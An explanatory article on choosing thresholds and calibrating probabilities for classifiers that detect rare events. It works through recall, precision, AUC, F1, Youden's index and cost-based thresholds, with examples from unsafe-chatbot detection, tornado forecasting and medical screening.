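# Threshold choice and probability calibration in classifiers that detect rare events

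## What do a rare-event classifier's scores, flags and error rates mean?

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes. Many classifiers look for something rare, such as a fraudulent payment, a cancer or an unsafe conversation with a chatbot. Usually, a model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags every case that scores at or above a threshold. A flag can lead to human review, a further test or an automatic response. The threshold determines how many real events the system misses and how many harmless cases it flags. Calibration is how well the scores match actual probabilities. A score of 0.3 is a correct probability only if the event is present in about 30% of the cases that receive it. Threshold choice and calibration are best explained together because people who want a detector to miss very little often build or adjust it in ways that make its scores far too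 high, and then read those scores as probabilities.

Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the event is present. If 100 of 100,000 conversations with an AI assistant are unsafe, the prevalence is 0.1%, which is a realistic figure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge and act against their own values. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rates per message are lower, between 0.01% and 0.05%.

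### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Logistic regression, a common model for detecting rare events, computes a score by multiplying each measured feature of a case by a weight and adding up the results plus a constant. It then converts this total, z, to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that this is strictly speaking not yet a classifier, because it outputs a number rather than a decision. It becomes one when somebody adds the rule "flag if the score is at least τ", where τ is the threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, likewise separates the statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) from the decision problem (should I take an umbrella?).

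Suppose a detector gives each of the 100,000 conversations one of only three scores. Real detectors give many more, but with three we can do every sum by hand.

| Score | Conversations | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| 0.0002 | 98,900 | 20 | 98,880 |

With the threshold at 0.04, the detector flags the 1,100 conversations in the top two rows. Every conversation now falls under one of four outcomes. There are 80 true positives (unsafe and flagged), 1,020 false positives (safe but flagged), 20 false negatives (unsafe but missed) and 98,880 true negatives (safe and left alone). The usual error rates are fractions of these counts:

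- Recall is the share of real events that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of non-events that the detector leaves alone: 98,880 of 99,900, or 99.0%. The remaining 1.0% is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real events: 80 of 1,100, or 7.3%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- The flag rate is the share of all cases that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly: 1,100 of 100,000, or 1.1%.

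In this example, recall is 80%, but a flagged conversation has only a 7.3% chance of being unsafe. That chance is the precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged, and specificity is the share of safe conversations that are not. Both depend on whether a conversation is truly unsafe, which nobody knows when it is flagged, whereas precision depends only on the flag, which is all the reviewer has. For that reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, regard precision as more relevant than recall and specificity in patient care. Precision also falls the most when the event is rare and the operator wants high recall.

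### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. The detector above has an accuracy of 98.96%. A detector that flags nothing gets the 99,900 safe conversations right and the 100 unsafe ones wrong, so its accuracy is 99.9%. It scores higher despite catching no unsafe conversations, because safe conversations outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1 and therefore almost entirely determine accuracy. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, make the same calculation for an event with a prevalence of 1%, where calling every patient low-risk is 99% accurate. They conclude that the problem is accuracy as a measure, and that rarity is not in itself a problem for a model.

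The paradox arose in tornado forecasting before computers existed. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental forecasts, each covering one district for a period of hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) sorts them into the four categories used today: 28 tornadoes forecast and observed, 72 false alarms, 23 tornadoes missed, and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Overall, 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

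Finley's forecasts were much better than that comparison suggests. They had a recall of 55% (28 of 51 tornadoes) and a precision of 28%, against a prevalence of 1.8%. In November of the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that amounts to recall plus specificity minus one. Finley scores 0.52 on this measure, and the forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero.

### Discrimination and calibration

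Recall, specificity and precision all depend on a threshold, while discrimination and calibration are properties of the scores alone. Discrimination is how well the scores rank events above non-events. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines calibration as the match between predicted probabilities and the frequencies observed afterwards.

The common summary of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The three-score detector has an AUC of 0.90. It is also perfectly calibrated, because each score equals the fraction of conversations with that score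 that are unsafe. For example, 40 of the 100 conversations with a score of 0.4 are unsafe, as are 40 of the 1,000 with a score of 0.04. The detector's scores add up to 100, the true number of unsafe conversations.

Halving every score keeps the conversations in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.90. If the threshold is halved too, the detector flags exactly the same 1,100 conversations. But the scores are now too low as probabilities. Conversations with a score of 0.2 are unsafe 40% of the time, and the scores add up to 50 unsafe conversations when there are 100. Doubling the original scores would make them too high without changing the ranking, so nobody could detect either error from the AUC.

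A model can rank patients better than another and still overestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had compared on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, nearly twice as many as the 110 QRISK2 would select.

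Researchers disagree about whether the AUC is a good measure for rare events. Bandeira and colleagues warn that the ROC curve can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, and suggest plotting precision against recall instead. Van Calster and colleagues reject this criticism in their 2024 guidance, arguing that the AUC measures ranking and was never meant to reflect anything else. The three-score detector shows why someone might hold either view. Its AUC of 0.90 correctly describes how it ranks conversations, but a reader who took that number to mean that most flags were right would be badly wrong. That risk seems a reason to report precision as well, rather than to drop the AUC.

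### Odds, log-odds and the measures of calibration

Halving and doubling don't work well on probabilities, since doubling 0.6 gives an impossible 1.2. Statisticians therefore work with odds and with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

The prevalence of 0.1% corresponds to odds of 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999, and the log-odds are ln(1/999) = −6.91. A log-odds of −0.405 converts back to odds of e^−0.405 = 0.667, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds, 0.667/1.667, gives a probability of 0.40. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero, and rare events have large negative log-odds.

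Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds whatever the starting probability, so 0.1% becomes almost 0.2% and 50% becomes 67%. The resulting probability always stays between 0 and 1. If prevalence changes but events and non-events otherwise look the same as before, every correct log-odds also shifts by the same amount.

The calibration intercept is the constant one would have to add to the log-odds of all scores to make them right on average. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimate it by fitting the equation

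log-odds of the event = a + log-odds of the score

to cases with known outcomes. A negative a means that the scores are too high, and a positive a that they are too low. For the halved scores above, a comes out at about 0.78. The calibration slope is the factor b in a second equation,

log-odds of the event = a′ + b × log-odds of the score,

and measures spread. Below 1, the scores are too extreme, too close to 0 and 1; above 1, they are too timid. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 in the 894 women whose data Van Calster and colleagues use as their 2024 case study. The spread was about right, but the level was too low, and 23% more women had cancer than the model's probabilities implied.

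Some papers report the a′ of the second equation as the calibration intercept, but the two are different. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits intercept and slope together and treats a negative intercept as a sign of overprediction. This interpretation can be wrong for rare events. With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.69, a typical case whose score has a log-odds of −6.9 becomes 0.9 × (−6.9) − 0.69 = −6.9, so it needs no correction even though the intercept is negative.

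A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the observed share of events against the average score, either for groups of cases with similar scores or as a smooth curve. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The halved scores would lie above it, and inflated scores would lie below it.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it. When events are rare, it is usually tiny, so it is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that gives every conversation a score of 0.001 gets a Brier score of 0.0010, compared with 0.00082 for the three-score detector and 0.00087 for its halved version. Many analysts therefore report the scaled Brier score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the baseline's. It is 0.18 for the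 original detector and 0.13 after halving.

### What a threshold changes

A threshold acts on scores that already exist. Moving it changes which cases the detector flags, and so changes recall, specificity, precision and accuracy. It does not change any score, and therefore cannot change discrimination or calibration either. Here is the same detector, with the same three scores, at three thresholds:

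| Threshold | Flags | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 100% | undefined | 99.90% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40% | 99.94% | 40% | 99.88% |
| 0.04 | 1,100 | 80% | 98.98% | 7.3% | 98.96% |

The first row uses a threshold of 0.5, the default in much standard software. This perfectly calibrated detector flags nothing at that threshold, because no conversation is more likely than not to be unsafe. The remedy is to tune the threshold. In a scikit-learn example for an insurance company, tuning for the company's own measure of value moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.02. This changes the labels but not the probabilities or the ROC curve.

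*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists as a myth the belief that the threshold is part of the model. Bandeira and colleagues likewise call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". A model therefore has no single recall. Wynants and colleagues report results for the ADNEX model at eight thresholds. Raising the threshold from 6% to 50% lowers its recall from 98% to 76% and raises its specificity from 61% to 90%.

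So if a detector tuned for high recall overstates the chance of the event, the cause is how the model was trained, how its scores were later rescaled, or how people read its flags. Lowering the threshold does not inflate the scores. People can misread flags even when the model is not at fault. Every score in the first table is correct, but a reviewer who takes each flag at the 0.04 threshold to mean "probably unsafe" will be wrong about 1,020 of the 1,100 flagged conversations.

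## What does higher recall cost when the event is rare?

Lowering a model's threshold can add flags but never removes any, because every case that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. Each new flag falls either on an event, which raises recall, or on a non-event, which lowers specificity. Recall therefore can't fall and specificity can't rise, whereas a better model can improve both.

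Lowering the threshold to raise recall usually reduces precision, and by a lot when the event is rare. The newly flagged cases have lower scores, so the share that are true events is usually smaller than among the cases already flagged. If that share is larger, precision rises.

### The ROC curve and its slope

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing and is at the bottom left of the curve. As the threshold falls, the detector moves up (more recall) and to the right (more false positives) until it flags everything.

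The slope of the ROC curve is the increase in recall per unit increase in the false positive rate. Suppose lowering the threshold slightly flags an additional share a of all events and an additional share b of all non-events. The curve rises by a and moves right by b, so its slope is a/b. This is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, or how many times more common that score is among events than among non-events.

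In the three-score detector from the previous section, 40% of unsafe conversations have a score of 0.04, compared with 0.96% of safe ones, so the ROC curve has a slope of 41.6 at that score. Multiplying the slope by the odds of the event, 1/999, gives 0.042, which is the ratio of the 40 unsafe to the 960 safe conversations with that score. So if the scores are calibrated, the threshold determines how many false alarms come with each additional event detected, and at a threshold of 0.04 there are 24. If higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, the curve gets flatter from left to right, and lowering the threshold further adds more false alarms for each additional event detected.

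### From recall and specificity to precision

Precision follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The detector flags a share of all cases equal to prevalence × recall correctly, and a share equal to (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) wrongly. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a flagged case is an event:

precision/(1 − precision) = prevalence/(1 − prevalence) × recall/(1 − specificity)

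The odds after a flag equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio of a flag. This ratio covers every case at or above the threshold, whereas the slope covers only the cases right at the threshold.

Suppose a detector with finer-grained scores can run at three thresholds on the same 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe:

| Recall | Specificity | Events caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision |
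|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 60 | 100 | 600 | 37.5% |
| 80% | 99% | 80 | 999 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 4,995 | 19 | 1.9% |

Raising recall from 60% to 80% catches 20 more unsafe conversations and adds 899 false alarms, about 45 for each extra conversation caught. Raising it from 80% to 95% catches 15 more and adds 3,996 false alarms, about 266 each. That is five times the overall average at 95% recall, which is 53 false alarms per unsafe conversation caught. If a review takes five minutes, each of those last 15 conversations takes about 22 hours of reviewing to find.

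A precision of 50% requires a flag to have a likelihood ratio of 999, so that there is only one false alarm for each event caught. At 80% recall, this allows only 80 false alarms among 99,900 safe conversations, a specificity of 99.92%. At 95% recall, it allows 95, which is 1/53 of the number in the last row. Raising recall does very little to reach this precision, since even a detector that caught every event would have a precision of only 9.1% at 99% specificity.

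### The same detector at different prevalences

A detector from biophysics had much the same difficulty at a higher prevalence. In *Automating the Expert Eye*, Rodriguez-Ramos (2026) trained a neural network on data from an atomic force microscope, which pulls single pairs of molecules apart and records the force as a curve. Most curves contain noise or unwanted kinds of contact. The network detects one pathway, in which part of a protein complex unfolds before the molecules separate. The test set had 970 curves, 13 of which showed this pathway. At a threshold of 0.5, the network found 12 of the 13 (92% recall) and correctly rejected 880 of the other 957 (92% specificity). The remaining 77 were false alarms, so precision was 13.5%.

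That is still useful, because a researcher has 89 curves to inspect instead of 970, and a flagged curve is ten times as likely to be an event as an average one. But the recall is uncertain because there are only 13 events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%.

Rodriguez-Ramos chose the threshold on a separate validation set of 105 curves, where the same network found 21 of 23 events and raised 6 false alarms. Recall (91%) and specificity (93%) were almost the same as in the test set, but precision was higher, at 78%, because events made up 21.9% of the validation curves and only 1.34% of the test curves. Rodriguez-Ramos deliberately made events rare in the test set. Events made up 8.56% of the full collection of 1,495 curves, and at that prevalence the test-set error rates would give a precision of about 52%.

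The validation results also show that catching each additional event adds more false alarms at lower thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 caught nine more events and added three false alarms, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 caught one more event and added seven. At the test set's prevalence, that last step would add about 145 false alarms per additional event, although this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single curve.

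All 89 flagged test curves scored above 0.5, but only 13.5% of them were events, so the scores were far too high as probabilities. The likely cause is the training, which used data with 21.9% events and weighted errors on events more heavily.

Precision measured on one set of chatbot conversations is just as hard to apply to another. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find mental-health conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. Two people independently coded a random sample of 370 conversations, and a third settled their disagreements. Against these labels, the classifier had a recall of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%.

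Precision, recall and specificity together determine how common mental-health conversations were in the sample. A precision of 67% means the odds that a flagged conversation was about mental health were 2.03 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.87/0.05 = 17.4, so the odds before a flag were 2.03/17.4 = 0.117, a prevalence of about 10%. With the same recall and specificity, precision would be 15% if only 1% of conversations were about mental health, and 1.7% if only 0.1% were.

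Even within WildChat, the 67% may not hold. The published rates imply that the classifier flagged about 13% of the coded sample, but it flagged only 4.9% of all 620,699 conversations under the study's broad definition of mental-health use. Under a narrow definition, which required an identifiable person explicitly seeking help, it flagged 0.21%. The human coders labeled each conversation only as related to mental health or not, so their validation doesn't give a precision for the narrow definition.

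All these conversions assume a prior shift, meaning that prevalence changes but events and non-events otherwise look the same. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) compares changes that do and don't fit this assumption, using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding randomly chosen non-events to the data left the AUC unchanged and lowered precision, as Bayes' rule predicts. Adding only copies of the lowest-scoring non-event raised the AUC and left precision steady, because the new cases scored too low to cause false alarms. A detector tested on difficult conversations could therefore have a higher specificity in ordinary traffic if most of the added conversations are obviously harmless, but only a sample of that traffic can show whether it does.

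### ROC curves or precision-recall curves?

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. For a given data set, each point on it corresponds to a point on the ROC curve, except where recall is zero (*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, 2026). The two curves therefore contain almost the same information, but they respond differently to prevalence. Random guessing gives a ROC AUC of 0.5 whatever the prevalence, while its precision equals the prevalence. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), when the share of events drops from 50% to 5%, a classifier's ROC AUC stays at 0.934, but its average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, falls from 0.918 to 0.463.

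Researchers have long disagreed about whether precision's sensitivity to prevalence is an advantage. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that it is. In their simulation, one point on a ROC curve represents 500 true positives and 160 false positives when there are 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events. With 10,000 non-events, true positives at that point stay at 500 but false positives rise to 1,600. Precision drops from 76% to 24%, but the ROC curve looks the same. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the argument that many false alarms can still give a low false-positive rate, because the rate is calculated by dividing them by the number of non-events.

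Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared five programs on a search for microRNA genes in a worm's genome, where 111 of 13,555 candidates were known genes. RNAmicro had the largest area under the ROC curve, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.772. So the choice of curve can change which program looks best.

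Richardson and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the prevalence can still calculate precision from the ROC curve. They simulated classifiers with one event for every 1, 9 or 99 non-events. The AUC stayed constant while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the prevalence from that area, or dividing by it, did not make results from different data sets comparable. For users who care only about the highest-scoring cases, they recommend measuring the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false-positive rate, such as 10%. That limit would be much too loose for the 100,000 conversations, where it would allow 9,990 false alarms, compared with 999 at a limit of 1%.

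The most useful contribution to the dispute is, I think, mathematical. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put both areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each event in turn, and average over the events:

AUC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

area under precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-positive rate/flag rate)

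Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to errors at the top of the ranking, where the detector flags few cases. Swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more near the top.

AUC and average precision respond to different improvements in the three-score detector, which starts with an AUC of 0.90 and an average precision of 0.19. If a new model moves the 60 safe conversations in the top group down to the middle group, average precision rises to 0.43 and the AUC stays at 0.90. If a different model leaves the top two groups alone but ranks the 20 unsafe conversations in the bottom group above all the safe ones there, the AUC rises to almost 1.00, while average precision reaches only 0.21. Yet this second model could catch all 100 unsafe conversations with 1,020 false alarms,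 whereas the original detector had to flag every conversation to do so.

McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC when missed events are harmful, as in early cancer screening, and the precision-recall area when false positives are costly and only the top of the list matters, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which gave no citation for the claim. They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which the event is more common. When they simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group.

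Their argument against the precision-recall area seems right to me for comparing models that will run at high recall. The precision-recall plot is still just as useful to someone who has to staff a review team, provided that the data have the prevalence the team will face. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out, in the context of detecting early cancer of the oesophagus, that neither area gives the number of false alarms. Calculating that number requires a threshold and a prevalence.

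### F1 and other metrics that depend on prevalence

The F1 score combines precision and recall at one threshold. It is their harmonic mean, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Because it includes false positives, it changes with prevalence even if recall and specificity don't. Here are the F1 scores of the three operating points above at three prevalences:

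| Recall and specificity | F1 at 0.1% | F1 at 10% | F1 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 99.9% | **0.46** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% and 99% | 0.14 | **0.85** | 0.88 |
| 95% and 95% | 0.04 | 0.79 | **0.95** |

The best operating point depends on prevalence. Someone who tuned this detector for F1 on a balanced test set would choose 95% recall, but on real traffic that setting would produce 4,995 false alarms and an F1 of 0.04. The force-spectroscopy detector had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its F1 fell from 84% on its validation set to about 24% on its test set.

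Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculated how several metrics change with prevalence when recall stays at 80% and specificity at 90%. As prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between flags and true classes, falls from 0.704 to 0.074. Accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90. A low F1 may therefore reflect only the event's rarity, and F1 scores from data sets with different prevalences are weak evidence of which model is better.

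Such metrics also have different best thresholds because they require different slopes on the ROC curve. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, considers metrics that add recall with a weight A and subtract the false-positive rate with a weight B. The best threshold is where the likelihood ratio, which is the slope of the ROC curve, equals B/A. For accuracy, A is the prevalence and B is one minus the prevalence, so the required ratio at 0.1% prevalence is 999. In the example, the ROC curve has an average slope of only 600 up to 60% recall, so flagging nothing is more accurate than any of the three operating points.

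Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, doesn't depend on prevalence. It therefore ranks the operating point with 95% recall and 95% specificity highest however rare the event is, and doesn't account for the growing number of false alarms per event. Nikolopoulos proposes another prevalence-independent metric, recall/(α × false-positive rate + 1 − α), in which the user sets α by judging how many false alarms a caught event is worth. That choice decides which of the three operating points scores highest. An α of 0.5 favours 95% recall, 0.95 favours 80%, and 0.99 favours 60%.

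## How should the threshold be chosen?

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for one more caught event. An operator who can state how many times worse a missed event is than a false alarm, and whose classifier outputs correct probabilities, can calculate the threshold with a simple formula. People often use rules that don't use this ratio, such as maximising F1 or requiring 90% recall. These rules still imply a ratio, and for rare events it can be one that nobody would defend.

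### The cost rule

Suppose a case has probability p of being an event, a false alarm costs c_FP, a missed event costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which rearranges to

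p ≥ c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. Here c_FP is the extra cost of flagging a non-event instead of leaving it alone, and c_FN is the extra cost of missing an event instead of flagging it. The threshold depends only on their ratio. If missing an unsafe conversation is as bad as 200 unnecessary reviews, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the classifier should flag a conversation even when it is 99% likely to be safe.

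Using a threshold of 10% implies that a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. Van Calster and colleagues give this as a common threshold for advanced surgery on ovarian tumours. When clinicians from several countries discussed it, their thresholds ranged from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones). Each ratio is an upper limit, reached only for patients right at the threshold. Patients with higher scores are more likely to have cancer, so the ratio among all selected patients is lower.

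Costs can also differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 40%, a $100 payment if it is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 4%.

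The harm done by missing a case depends on what flagging it would have achieved. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The threshold for prescribing it is a 10% risk, because treating 100 patients at that risk prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. By the same logic, a review team that can rarely help anyone should have a higher threshold than one that usually can.

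The threshold does not depend on prevalence. If events become rarer, correct probabilities fall and fewer cases reach it. The rule works only if the scores are correct probabilities. If a score of 0.1 goes with a true probability of 2%, cases at a threshold of 0.1 produce 49 false alarms per event, when the operator meant to accept nine. Elkan therefore recommends training the model on the data as given and applying the threshold to its probability estimates. For models that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, he suggests finding the equivalent threshold by experiment.

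### Net benefit and decision curves

The same cost ratio can be used to score a whole detector. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after converting them at the exchange rate that the threshold t implies:

net benefit = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t))/N

where N is the number of cases. The unit is true positives per case, so a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as catching seven events per 100 cases with no false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero.

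The previous section described a detector with three possible operating points on 100,000 conversations, 100 of them unsafe. Here is its net benefit per 100,000 conversations at three cost ratios:

| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | 60% recall | 80% recall | 95% recall | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 0.091 | **50** | −20 | −405 | −9,890 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.0099 | 59 | **70** | 45 | −899 |
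| 500 false alarms | 0.0020 | 60 | 78 | **85** | −100 |

The best of the three settings changes when the cost ratio passes 45 and again when it passes 266. These are the numbers of extra false alarms per extra event detected, as calculated in the previous section. At a ratio of 10, two of the three settings are worse than having no detector.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the curves for flagging everyone and flagging no one. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with an invented study of men who might need a prostate biopsy, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, using their model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. Biopsying everyone is better only at thresholds below 2% or 3%. They plot the curve only up to 20%, because they think no reasonable patient or doctor would demand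 a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

The relative harm of false alarms and missed events sets the threshold in advance, so scores that are too high or too low can reduce net benefit. The AUC doesn't measure this error. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that models trained on rebalanced data can even have a negative net benefit.

When people disagree about the relative harm of false positives and missed events, Vickers and colleagues look for a model with the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold. This doesn't settle the choice if two models' net benefit curves cross. A plain average of net benefit over the range is hard to interpret because the value of a false positive changes with the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives a well-defined average from a version of the Brier score restricted to the relevant thresholds.

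### What do rules without stated costs imply?

*Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* notes that every classification rule implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has considered it, and recommends checking that the ratio isn't absurd. This is easy to check for the three-score detector from the first section. For each unsafe conversation caught, flagging the 100 top-scoring conversations produces 1.5 false alarms, flagging the next 1,000 produces 24, and flagging the remaining 98,900 produces 4,944.

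| Rule | Flags | Recall | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum F1 | 100 | 40% | 4 |
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | 100 | 40% | 1.5 to 24 |
| Capacity for 500 reviews | 500 | 56% | 24 |
| Maximum Youden's index | 1,100 | 80% | 999 |
| Recall of at least 80% | 1,100 | 80% | 24 to 4,944 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 100,000 | 100% | 4,944 or more |

Youden's index, the measure that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts, is recall plus specificity minus one. Flagging a case with probability p adds, on average, p/(number of events) to recall and (1 − p)/(number of non-events) to the false-positive rate, so it raises the index exactly when p is above the prevalence. Collell, Prelec and Patil (2018), in *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, prove this for the average of recall and specificity, which is highest at the same threshold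 as Youden's index. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the threshold is therefore 0.001, and a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms.

Youden's index gives the two error rates equal weight, so the weight of a single error depends on how common the event is. With 100 events and 99,900 non-events, one miss changes its rate as much as 999 false alarms change theirs. Many users nevertheless think the index treats both errors equally, and *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes it as giving false positives and false negatives equal weight. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that at a prevalence of 25%, one missed patient counts as much as three healthy people wrongly diagnosed, and at 75% the ratio is reversed. An oncologist who used the index would have to value a missed lung cancer differently in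 men and in women, because the disease is more prevalent in men. According to Smits, the index can still suit screening for a rare disease when a positive result leads only to a visit to the doctor.

Maximising F1 gives a miss much less weight. F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of flags plus the number of events. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the maximum F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for calibrated scores. The three-score detector has a maximum F1 of 0.40, so its threshold is 0.20 and a miss counts as four false alarms.

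The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on how good the detector is, which has nothing to do with the harm of a miss. A worse detector has a lower maximum F1, and so a lower threshold. If a classifier gives every case the same score, F1 is highest when it flags everything. Lipton and colleagues warn that a system tuned for F1 to tag medical articles, with 26,853 possible labels, would often assign a rare label because it had no useful information about that label. The threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch. A case with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if all the others are less likely to be events, but not if there are many others with probabilities of 0.5, because the threshold is then about 1/3.

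The number of false alarms needed to meet a recall floor is hidden until someone looks at the scores. In the table, moving the floor from 80% to 90% raises the number of false alarms for the next event detected from 24 to 4,944, and the detector has to flag every conversation. Van Calster and colleagues say that demanding at least 90% sensitivity "seems reasonable at face value" but has no basis in decision theory, because it can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. A regulator may still prefer a floor because it is easy to audit, and the operator can work out how many false alarms the floor implies before agreeing to it.

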